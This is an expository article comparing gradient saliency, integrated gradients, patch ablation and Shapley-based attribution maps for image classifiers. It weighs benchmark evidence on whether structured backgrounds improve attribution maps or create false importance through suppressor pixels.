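# How Shapley, gradient and ablation attribution maps behave on structured and random backgrounds

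## Attribution maps, background noise and two standards of correctness

An attribution map scores each pixel or patch of an image by how much it mattered to a model's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. Developers use these maps to debug image classifiers, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its recommendation. Nobody can tell from a real photograph what the correct map is, so researchers often test attribution methods on artificial images in which they have chosen which pixels matter.

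*ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of images in which a small picture, 32 pixels on a side, is placed on a background 224 pixels on a side. The background is either random speckle or a photograph, such as one of a flower. A network learns to classify the small picture into one of ten classes, such as frog, truck and ship. The small picture takes up 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, about 2 per cent. The rest is irrelevant, meaning statistically independent of the label, because the background is drawn at random without regard to the class. If the small picture shows a frog, where should an attribution map for the answer "frog" put its weight?

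With some backgrounds, and some ways of inserting the frog into the picture, a network can gain accuracy from pixels that have nothing to do with frogs. An attribution map that marks those pixels may then describe the network accurately, but benchmarks of this kind grade maps by whether they mark the frog.

### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

Write *x* for the image as a list of *d* pixel values, and *f(x)* for the network's score for one class. If *f* were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks by approximating *f* near the given image with a linear function. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of *f*, so the map, known as gradient saliency, is

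$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For colour images, they kept the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so this method needs the least computation of any in use. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

A two-pixel example makes the differences between methods easy to see. Let *f(x₁, x₂)* = min(*x₁, x₂*), the brightness of the darker pixel, and let the image be (1, 3), so the output is 1. A small increase in the first pixel's brightness raises the output by the same amount, but a small increase in the second's has no effect. Gradient saliency is therefore (1, 0).

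Derivatives measure only the effect of very small changes to the image, and a network's output can be constant over a range of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example *f(x)* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the derivative is 0, so saliency gives *x* no importance, even though only *x* could have changed the output from 0 to 1.

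Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline *x′*: an input that stands for absence, often a black image. The method averages the gradient over the straight path from baseline to image and multiplies the average by how far the pixel has moved:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is correct. Integrated gradients always add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, a property called completeness. This holds because the output's rate of change at each point of the path is the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times pixel movement, and integrating that sum along the path gives the total change. For min(*x₁, x₂*) with baseline (0, 0), the first pixel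 is darker along the whole path, so it receives all the attribution and the map is again (1, 0).

Programs approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough, and Shi and colleagues used 10 steps. DeepLIFT, a related method, produces a similar decomposition in one backward pass by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline and passing the differences back through the layers.

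Integrated gradients multiply by the pixel's distance from the baseline, whereas saliency has no factor for the pixel's own brightness. With a black baseline, integrated gradients therefore assign zero to any black pixel, including those in the background, even if it affects the network's output.

### Patch ablation

The most direct way to test whether a region of an image mattered is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether a classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

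For a patch *P*, the score is the change in output when the baseline replaces the patch:

$$A_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } P \text{ set to the baseline})$$

In the two-pixel example with a zero baseline, blacking out either pixel lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. The ablation map is therefore (1, 1), which sums to 2 although there was only 1 to distribute, because ablation gives full credit to each of the features that work jointly. It gives no credit to features that can replace one another. For max(*x₁, x₂*) at (1, 1), blacking out one pixel leaves the maximum at 1, so the ablation map is (0, 0).

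Shi and colleagues divided their 224-pixel images into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels and set each to zero in turn, so a map took about 50 runs of the network, where ablating each pixel separately would have taken 50,000. The resulting map is coarser because every pixel in a square gets the same score. The grid also fits some images better than others. For example, its middle square coincides exactly with an object placed at the centre.

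### The Shapley value

Ablation removes a feature from one context only, the complete image. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team, averages over every context. Call the set of all features *N*, and let *v(S)* be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

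The bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all *d*! orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three pixels, this fraction is 1/3 for joining an empty image, 1/6 for joining each of the other two pixels alone, and 1/3 for joining both together. So the Shapley value is a feature's average effect when the features appear one at a time in random order.

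Shapley values average over the two orders in which the toy example's pixels can be revealed. Revealing the first pixel leaves the minimum at 0, because the other pixel is still black. Revealing the second then raises it to 1, so the second pixel gets the credit. In the reverse order, the first pixel gets the credit. The Shapley values are therefore (½, ½), whereas integrated gradients gave (1, 0) and ablation gave (1, 1). All three results are arithmetically correct. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to compare integrated gradients, their own method, with Shapley values, and call the preference between those two results "somewhat subjective".

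Shapley's rule is the only one that distributes the whole total, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes *v*, and is linear in *v*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a corresponding result for machine learning. Among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. They called the approach SHAP, a name now used for a family of methods.

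All of this assumes that the value function *v* is given, but an image network needs a number at every pixel, so pixels can't be left out. Defining *v* therefore requires a rule for replacing absent pixels, for example with zero, a value from another image, or a value that is plausible given the visible pixels. The uniqueness theorem applies once that rule is chosen but doesn't determine which rule to choose, and different rules can produce quite different maps of the same network.

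### What programs compute in place of the exact value

The sum runs over every subset of the features, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Twenty features need about a million evaluations of *v*, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at roughly that number. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 features, so its number of subsets has 1,234 digits.

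Shapley sampling avoids this by drawing a modest number of random orderings. For each ordering, the program starts from the baseline image, reveals the pixels one by one, and credits each pixel with the resulting change in output. Averaging these credits across orderings gives unbiased estimates of the true Shapley values, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings. But each ordering needs one run of the network per pixel, which Sundararajan and colleagues point out is 10,000 runs for a 100 by 100 pixel image.

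Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the problem as a regression. The program draws random masks, each of which keeps some features and removes the others, runs the network on every masked image, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the mask. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that they equal the Shapley values if the fit covers all possible masks and gives a mask that keeps *s* of the *d* features the weight

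$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

With four features, a mask that keeps one or three of them has weight 1/4, and a mask that keeps two has weight 1/8. Nearly empty and nearly full images get the most weight because they come closest to isolating one feature. The completely empty and completely full images have infinite weight, so the program turns them into exact constraints. With thousands of separate pixels, the regression has thousands of unknowns and needs thousands of masks to determine the fit. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number of masks needed, but again lowers the resolution.

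Gradient SHAP is faster because it uses derivatives. It picks a baseline at random from a collection, picks a random point on the straight line from there to the image, multiplies the gradient at that point by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and averages many such products:

$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

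This is integrated gradients averaged over baselines. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark that covers sixteen attribution methods, ran it with a zero baseline. If that is the only baseline, the formula reduces to a random estimate of ordinary integrated gradients, which for min(*x₁, x₂*) gives (1, 0) instead of the Shapley value (½, ½). Having SHAP in a method's name therefore doesn't guarantee that its maps approximate the Shapley sum, and readers need to check which variant produced any "SHAP" results.

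### Independent and coherent backgrounds

Independent noise, also called white noise or random noise, is background in which each pixel is drawn separately at random, so one pixel carries no information about its neighbour. It looks like the static on an untuned television. In a coherent background, also called structured, structural or correlated, nearby pixels are related, as they are in a photograph or in smoothed noise. With smoothed noise, the experimenter can control exactly how strongly they are related.

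Clark and colleagues used three kinds of background in images of 64 by 64 pixels: independent noise, the same noise after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. The blur produces broad, cloudy blotches. Away from the borders, neighbouring pixels have a correlation above 0.99, and pixels ten apart have a correlation of about 0.78. Shi and colleagues compared independent noise with photographs of flowers. All these backgrounds are unrelated to the label, but they differ in how their pixels relate to each other.

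The way the object enters the image matters as much. A pasted object replaces the background pixels it covers, like a sticker. Shi and colleagues pasted their frogs and trucks, either always in the centre or at a random position. An overlaid object combines with the background, as when one projects a slide onto patterned wallpaper. Clark and colleagues overlaid simple shapes of four square blocks, a T or an L, and most of their images follow the recipe

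$$x = \alpha\,a + (1 - \alpha)\,\eta$$

where *a* is the shape, *η* the background and *α* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the shape shows. In one of their four tasks the shape multiplies the background: *x* = (1 − *α a*) *η*.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4 in the background and 1 in the object. Pasting the object replaces the 0.4 with 1. Overlaying it with *α* = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so most of the network's input inside the object's outline is still background. If the background is also coherent, the pixels just outside the outline are a good guide to the noise inside, and a network could subtract that noise. Statisticians call inputs like these outside pixels suppressors. They are unrelated to the label but help prediction by revealing noise that the model can remove from an informative input.

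### Faithful to the model, correct about the data

Suppose a network classifies road signs by colour and uses the brightness of the wall behind each sign to correct for the lighting. A map faithful to the model highlights the wall because the output depends on it. But the wall's brightness is not associated with the sign's colour, so a map that is correct about the data leaves the wall blank.

Clark and colleagues, who give background lighting as an example of a suppressor, use the second standard. They count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, or if the designer built one in. They treat importance assigned to any other pixel as a false positive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the first standard in *AttributionLab*, where they require the features in a map to match whichever inputs influence the network's output.

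In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use two experiments to argue that the appropriate standard depends on the use. They compared two versions of the Shapley value. One fills in absent features without regard to the features present, and gives no credit to inputs that the model ignores. The other fills them in according to the correlations in the data, so it shares credit among correlated inputs, including those the model ignores.

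In the first experiment, they trained a model on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by importance, and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations. That version suits somebody turned down for a loan, who needs to know what this particular model responds to. The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that shares credit recovered more of the 40. The model had kept some genes and dropped others that were nearly interchangeable with them, and a biologist looking for causes would want to know about both.

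The biologist's standard is similar but not identical to the one Clark and colleagues use in *XAI-TRIS*. A method that shares importance among correlated pixels can assign some to a background pixel that is correlated with an object pixel but has no association with the label. Under the *XAI-TRIS* rule, that background pixel must receive none. From here on, "correct about the data" refers to the stricter *XAI-TRIS* rule.

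Maps can also differ from the designer's intentions on the object itself. A network that tells squares from circles might use the whole square, the straight edges or just the corners, with the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with informative objects both at the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, and their test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of that network leaves the centre blank, so it would score lower on a benchmark that treats both sets of objects as the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues concluded that data design alone cannot supply a ground truth for faithfulness, and they set the weights of their test networks by hand to know what the output depends on.

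### How benchmarks score a map

*ChaosMining* and *XAI-TRIS* score a map by comparing it with a region that the designer marked as relevant. These scores measure whether the map is correct about the data. They reflect its faithfulness to the trained network only to the extent that the network relies on that region and nothing else.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. To turn a map into a region, Shi and colleagues blurred it slightly, took the 1,024 highest-scoring pixels (the number in the pasted object), and drew the smallest rectangle that contained them. A rectangle of the right size but shifted 8 pixels to one side scores 768/1,280, or 0.6. A rectangle that spans the whole image scores about 0.02, and the networks in their study that had learned nothing scored about the same.

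The rectangle around the top pixels is sensitive to outliers. If 1,023 of the 1,024 top pixels lie on an object at the centre of the image and the last one lies in a corner, the rectangle stretches to that corner and the IoU falls to about 0.06. The blurring makes a lone stray pixel unlikely, but a small bright blob far from the object has the same effect.

Precision among the top *k* pixels avoids this. It is the fraction of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that are truly relevant, where *k* is the number of truly relevant pixels in the image, so the map with one stray pixel scores 0.999. A random map scores, on average, the share of the image that the object occupies. Because precision depends only on which pixels are in the top *k*, two maps with the same top pixels get the same score even if one spreads a lot of weight thinly over the background.

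Importance mass accuracy picks up exactly that. It is the importance inside the relevant region divided by the importance in the whole image:

$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{relevant}} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where *sᵢ* is the map's score for pixel *i*. A value of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the weight is false-positive importance. A map that puts all its weight on the frog's left eye scores a perfect 1, and Clark and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason, since a network may well rely on part of the object. But the total is sensitive to the size of the image. When the background has fifty times as many pixels as the object, a faint haze over it can outweigh a bright spot on the object.

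Earth mover's distance accounts for how far misplaced importance is from where it should be. If the map is a pile of sand and the relevant region is the shape the sand should fill, the distance is the least total work, measured as amount times distance moved, needed to turn one into the other. Clark and colleagues divide it by the greatest distance between any two pixels and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. The resulting scores tend to be high. For example, if the true region is an 8 by 8 pixel block in a 64 by 64 image, and the map marks a block of the same size 9 pixels to the side, the importance mass accuracy is 0 but the earth mover's score is 0.90.

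On measures like these, the two benchmarks give conflicting results for coherent backgrounds. Shi and colleagues found that gradient saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and patch ablation generally located pasted objects better on photographs than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues used overlaid shapes and a set of methods that included several Shapley approximations, and found that smoothing the noise made the maps worse in most cases.

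## The view that structured backgrounds make maps better

Shi and colleagues found that their neural networks generally classified small pictures more accurately against photographs than against random speckle, and that most of the attribution maps also located the object better. The result surprised them. Speckle contains no shapes that a network could mistake for a frog or a truck, and a small picture stands out against it. If the finding holds in general, tests on independent noise understate how well maps work on real images, where most backgrounds are coherent.

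### The ChaosMining image test

The small pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs, and the structured backgrounds came from Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs. The random backgrounds were Gaussian noise. Each small picture was placed either at the centre of the background or at a random position. The two kinds of background and two placements gave four datasets, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images. The validation images used different small pictures and flowers from the training images.

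Shi and colleagues tested eight architectures, training each for 30 passes through the data. AlexNet and VGG13, two older convolutional networks, performed no better than chance. Shi and colleagues think this is probably because they lack skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, although GoogleNet learned well without them. DenseNet121, ResNet18 and ResNet50 also learned well. With the object in the centre, ResNet50 classified 83.2 per cent of images correctly on noise and 87.7 per cent on photographs. The other two architectures were vision transformers, which cut the image into square tokens before processing it. Their performance dropped the most when the object moved around.

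None of the benchmark's four attribution methods is a Shapley method, and Shi and colleagues list SHAP among the techniques they left for future work. Patch ablation is a poor substitute because it only measures the effect of removing a patch from an otherwise complete image. With 49 patches, that case gets 1/49 of the weight in a Shapley value, and the rest goes to images with more patches missing.

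*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared Gradient SHAP with integrated gradients on eleven networks and three collections of real images. The fraction of top-ranked pixels that lay on the annotated region never differed by more than 0.004 between the two methods in the 33 combinations of network and collection. Gradient SHAP would therefore probably have scored much like integrated gradients on the flower and noise images. No similar comparison is available for Shapley sampling or Kernel SHAP.

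The table gives the mean IoU for the four convolutional networks that learned well.

| Method | Centred, noise | Centred, photograph | Random position, noise | Random position, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Patch ablation | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Even a perfect map would not score 1, because Shi and colleagues blurred the maps before scoring, with a standard deviation of 6 pixels. If a map marked the 32-pixel object evenly and nothing else, its 1,024 highest pixels after the blur would form a square with rounded corners, 34 pixels across. The rectangle around them would have an IoU of 1,024/1,156, or 0.89. Ablation's 0.84 on centred objects is therefore close to the best one could expect.

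Maps were better on photographs in five of the six comparisons in the table. Shi and colleagues wrote that all attribution methods improved with structured noise, but saliency did not change when objects were at random positions. Their finding that saliency almost always beats the other methods also depends on placement. Saliency did much better than the others at random positions, but for centred objects ablation beat it slightly on noise and clearly on photographs.

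### How the patch grid affects ablation

Shi and colleagues suggest that ablation did so well on centred objects in photographs because it removes whole patches, and a patch of a photograph has some meaning as a unit, unlike a patch of speckle. A simpler explanation is that the middle patch in the grid of 32-pixel patches coincides with the centred object. If that patch gets the highest score, the map already has the right size, shape and position before it is blurred.

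An object at a random position rarely lines up with a patch. Let *a* be the fraction of the object's width that falls within the best-fitting column of the grid, and *b* the fraction of its height within the best-fitting row. Both lie between ½ and 1. Measured in patches, the object and the best patch share an area of *ab* and together cover 2 − *ab*, so the IoU is *ab*/(2 − *ab*). An object 8 pixels off the grid in both directions gets 0.39 at best from a single patch, and one 16 pixels off gets 0.14. The average over all positions is

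$$4\int_{1/2}^{1}\int_{1/2}^{1}\frac{ab}{2-ab}\,da\,db \approx 0.41$$

The blur enlarges the rectangle by a pixel on each side and raises this average by only about 0.01. Ablation scored 0.40 on photographs, about what a method would score if it always chose the best patch but could not pick out anything smaller than a patch.

The IoU can exceed 0.41. If an object lies exactly halfway between two patches and both get the same score, the blur puts the peak of the map at their shared border, and the IoU is about 0.48, compared with 0.33 for one patch alone. This requires nearly equal scores, because when one patch clearly outscores its neighbours, most of the top pixels lie inside it.

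The grid accounts for nearly all of ablation's sensitivity to position. On photographs, ablation's score fell from 0.84 to 0.40 when the object moved off centre, and the grid alone would lower it from 0.89 to 0.41. Saliency, which has no grid, fell only from 0.76 to 0.68. So ablation's lead over saliency on centred objects is not evidence that removing patches explains a network better. With smaller patches, or a grid shifted by half a patch, the ranking might well have been different.

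The grid is the same on noise and on photographs, so it does not explain the background's effect. For centred objects, ablation reached 79 per cent of the highest score the grid allows on noise and 95 per cent on photographs. For randomly placed objects, the figures were about 85 and 98 per cent. The gain in score from noise to photographs was smaller at random positions (0.05) than in the centre (0.14), mainly because a misaligned grid leaves less room for improvement.

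The results for ViT_l_32 are evidence against the idea that the coherence of a patch explains that gain. This vision transformer uses tokens 32 pixels wide, so a centred object fills exactly one token and one ablation patch. Ablating that patch removes the whole object and leaves every other token unchanged. If ablation benefits from coherent backgrounds because it works in patches, this network should show the benefit clearly, but its ablation score was higher on noise (0.709) than on photographs (0.542).

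The same geometry helps to explain why ViT_l_32 did better than ViT_b_16 on centred objects but worse on randomly placed ones. A randomly placed object usually touches four of ViT_l_32's tokens and fills a quarter of their combined area. With ViT_b_16, whose tokens are only 16 pixels wide, it usually touches nine and fills 44 per cent. Larger tokens therefore mix more background in with the object, and Shi and colleagues give the same explanation.

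Fixed patches also cause problems outside artificial benchmarks. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) point out in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* that coarse masks can miss small pieces of evidence, while fine ones need a great many runs of the network. Their method covers large squares first, then subdivides only those whose removal changes the output. In artificial scenes up to 8,192 pixels on a side, the highest point of its map fell on the target at least 99.5 per cent of the time.

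Danese and colleagues also tested a control map that is always brightest in the middle, whatever the network does. A similar control would have been useful in *ChaosMining*. On crops of lymph-node slides with annotated tumours, the control map ranked a tumour pixel above a normal pixel 68 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for sliding-patch ablation. In the half of the flower and noise images with centred placement, a map that always marked the middle square would score 0.89 on either background. The random placements are therefore a fairer test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In those images, only integrated gradients did much better on photographs than on noise.

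### Better networks and better maps

Shi and colleagues' other explanation is that a network that predicts well also produces good maps. On this view, coherence improves the maps indirectly, by helping the network predict.

Their main evidence comes from an experiment without images. They wrote 15 formulas, each with between one and ten relevant inputs, and by default added 100 irrelevant inputs drawn independently. A small network learned to predict the formula's value from 8,000 examples, with another 2,000 held out for testing. They then changed one setting at a time, such as the amount of data, the label noise or the learning rate. Changes that improved the predictions generally also raised the share of relevant inputs among those a method ranked highest. The maps also improved during training at about the same pace as the network. Because the irrelevant inputs were all independent, coherence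 among them can't explain this link between accuracy and map quality.

The experiment also showed that a method can rank inputs well while getting their values wrong. Saliency identified the relevant inputs best but reproduced the true derivatives poorly. Integrated gradients, which came closest to the correct attribution values, identified fewer relevant inputs. IoU depends on which pixels rank highest, so it favors methods that, like saliency, are good at identifying relevant inputs.

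Fewer misclassified images can't explain all of the improvement on photographs. If a map had a fixed IoU whenever the network classified the image correctly and zero otherwise, ResNet50's rise in accuracy from 83.2 to 87.7 per cent would, as a rough estimate, raise the average IoU by about 5 per cent. Across the four convolutional networks, the scores for centred objects rose by 10 per cent for saliency, 20 per cent for ablation and 31 per cent for integrated gradients. A better network might also give cleaner maps for the images that both networks classify correctly. Testing this would require comparing the backgrounds at equal accuracy, for example by stopping ResNet50's training on photographs when it reached 83.2 per cent. Shi and colleagues trained every network for the same 30 passes.

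Cedro and Chlebus tested how network size and pretraining affect attribution maps on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. They compared smaller and larger networks of the same family, using five attribution methods and two map scores. Of 90 comparisons, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network scored best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Pretraining usually improved prediction, but it raised the map scores in only 15 of 60 comparisons. In another 15, the networks trained from scratch did as well or better.

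Size and pretraining are only proxies for accuracy, but the lung X-rays allow a more direct comparison. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.77, meaning it gave a diseased patient a higher score than a healthy one 77 per cent of the time, and the pretrained version reached 0.87. In the saliency maps, the fraction of top-ranked pixels inside the annotated region was 0.020 for the weaker network and 0.019 for the stronger one. A random map would score about 0.014, because the regions cover 1.4 per cent of the image on average. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may be using cues outside the annotated regions, and add that the scores are sensitive to small position errors because the regions are so small.

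These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues. The networks in *ChaosMining* range from ones that guess at random to ones that are right more than 80 per cent of the time, and the label depends by design on the pasted picture. Cedro and Chlebus mostly compared networks that had all learned their task, on images where the surroundings may also carry information. A network that has learned nothing can't be expected to produce a map that shows where the object is. Among networks that have learned their task, accuracy seems to be a poor predictor of map quality.

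### Other differences between the two backgrounds

Besides coherence, speckle and flower photographs differ in brightness and contrast, which Shi and colleagues did not match. The strength of the noise is also uncertain, because descriptions of the benchmark give its variance as 0.33 in one place and 1 in another.

Contrast matters most for integrated gradients, which multiply the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, here zero. Suppose the average gradient is 0.02 at an object pixel and 0.01 at a background pixel, and the object pixel has the value 0.2, so its attribution is 0.004. If the background pixel has the value 0.6, its attribution is 0.006 and it outranks the object pixel, but if its value is 0.2, its attribution is 0.002 and it ranks below. Saliency uses only the gradient, so it ranks the object pixel higher in both cases. A background with values closer to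 zero could therefore improve integrated gradients a lot, even if it isn't coherent.

The table fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. At random positions, the score of integrated gradients nearly doubled on photographs, while the score of saliency stayed the same. A control that Shi and colleagues did not run could settle the matter. Shuffling the pixels of each flower photograph would keep its brightness and contrast but destroy its coherence. If integrated gradients did as well on the shuffled flowers as on the real ones, coherence would not be the cause.

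Preprocessing can also affect results about where saliency falls. *ConwayNet* (2026) compared ordinary convolutional networks with ones in which neighbouring units inhibit each other, and measured how much saliency fell on the object and how much on the background. On colour images, the inhibiting network concentrated its saliency on the object more than the ordinary one did, but it did worse than the ordinary one when the colour channels were normalised differently.

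The number of distinct backgrounds is another difference. The training part of Flowers102 has only 1,020 photographs, so each appears behind about 49 small pictures of various classes. A network can't memorise the right answer from a flower that appears with many different answers. But if every noise background was new, each came with a single answer, and a large network could memorise it from the speckle. That would make the network less accurate on new images and more likely to respond to the background. In Shi and colleagues' formula experiment, wider networks predicted worse, and the researchers suspect this was because the networks memorised irrelevant inputs.

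It is also unclear whether the networks were pretrained. The abstract describes them as trained from scratch, but the appendix mentions pretrained vision models from a standard software library. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs would have an obvious advantage on flowers, since speckle is unlike anything they have processed before. AlexNet and VGG13 failed, which suggests that the abstract is right, because pretrained versions of both should have done better than random guessing.

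The blur, by contrast, probably reduces the measured advantage of photographs. Blurring with a standard deviation of 6 pixels averages over several hundred neighbours, which shrinks fluctuations that are independent from pixel to pixel by a factor of about 20 but hardly affects broad blotches. If attribution on the background resembles the background itself, speckled on noise and blotchy on photographs, the blur removes far more of the stray peaks on noise than on photographs.

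### Sound, and experiments since 2024

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with sound. Each example had ten channels. One contained a spoken word, such as "left" or "seven", and the other nine contained either random noise or recordings of rainforest animals. The network had to identify the word, and a good map had to give the most importance to its channel. Networks and maps again did better with the structured background, except for a plain recurrent network (RNN). Shi and colleagues suggest that structured data is easier for networks to encode. The test avoids one complication, the patch grid, but it covers only the case where the word is always in the same channel. When the word could be in any channel, none of the networks learned the task.

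Nobody appears to have since repeated the image experiment with objects pasted on both noise and photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) used a similar design, placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Its networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, so networks can learn to ignore even a very busy coherent background. But the experiment had no version on independent noise, so it can't show that coherent backgrounds are easier than noise.

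*ContextShift* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise from networks trained on the backgrounds in question. This benchmark replaces image backgrounds and measures how well object detectors, which mark the objects they recognise with boxes, still perform. Solid colours reduced performance least, and smooth gradients reduced it slightly more. Low-frequency noise, which looks like blurred speckle, reduced it most, mainly because detectors missed objects altogether. The comparison leaves out independent noise, which might have been worse still, but it shows that a coherent background can seriously hinder a network that has not learned to ignore it.

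The closest later tests of the maps themselves use overlaid shapes like those of Clark and colleagues. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that pixels of smoothed noise can act as suppressors in these images. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) kept the strength of the shape fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method it compared got worse except PatternLocal, the paper's own method.

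## The view that structured backgrounds create false importance

Stefan Haufe and his colleagues in Berlin expect attribution maps to get worse when the background becomes coherent, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found. Since 2014 they have argued that an accurate classifier often needs suppressor pixels to remove noise from the object, and that most attribution methods then mark those pixels as important. A classifier can't use background pixels this way when the noise is independent. *XAI-TRIS* is the group's main test of that prediction on images.

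### The rule behind the argument

The group's case starts from the rule behind the *XAI-TRIS* scores, that an important feature must be associated with the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, state it as a necessary condition:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; p(x_j, y) \neq p(x_j)\,p(y) \text{ for some } x_j, y$$

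The rule applies only to pixels that a map marks as important, so it identifies false positives but not omissions. A network may ignore a pixel that is associated with the label, and a map that leaves such a pixel blank doesn't break the rule.

They argue for it by describing what people might wrongly conclude from a map. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so its output depends on sex. A clinician who sees "sex" marked as important may well wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk. Clark and colleagues add that a researcher might choose a highlighted suppressor as a drug target, and that changing it would have no effect on the disease.

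The rule is also practical, because whoever generates the data knows which features carry the label and can mark a map right or wrong without first working out what the network does.

### Two pixels with shared noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two pixels. The label *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

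$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms are Gaussian, with standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂* and correlation *c*. Since *x₂* contains no signal, a classifier using only *x₂* would do no better than chance.

If the noise terms are correlated, though, *x₂* is a clue to the noise in *x₁*. The best estimate of *η₁* from *x₂* is (*c s₁/s₂*)*x₂*, and the best classifier subtracts it. The classifier answers +1 when

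$$x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 > 0$$

and −1 otherwise. The weights on the two pixels are therefore in the ratio 1 to −*c s₁/s₂*.

If *s₁²* = 0.8, *s₂²* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the factor in front of *x₂* is 1.01. For an image with label +1 and noise terms −1.2 and −0.9, *x₁* is −0.2 and *x₂* is −0.9, so a classifier that used only *x₁* would get the label wrong. Subtracting 1.01 × (−0.9) from *x₁* gives 0.71, which has the correct sign. Over all images, using *x₂* raises the best possible accuracy from 87 to 97 per cent.

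The gradient of a linear model is its weights. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are 0.70 for *x₁* and −0.71 for *x₂*. Gradient saliency ignores the sign, so it gives the pixel without any signal about the same importance as the informative one. At *c* = 0 the weight on *x₂* is zero, so the map is correct about the data. At *c* = 0.4 the weight on *x₂* is half the weight on *x₁*.

The false importance can also exceed the true importance. If *x₂* holds only a weak copy of the noise, the classifier has to amplify it before subtracting it. Wilming and colleagues give a case with *s₁²* = 1, *s₂²* = 0.15 and *c* = −0.8, in which *x₂* has more than twice the weight of *x₁*. Keeping only the top-ranked pixel would then select the wrong one.

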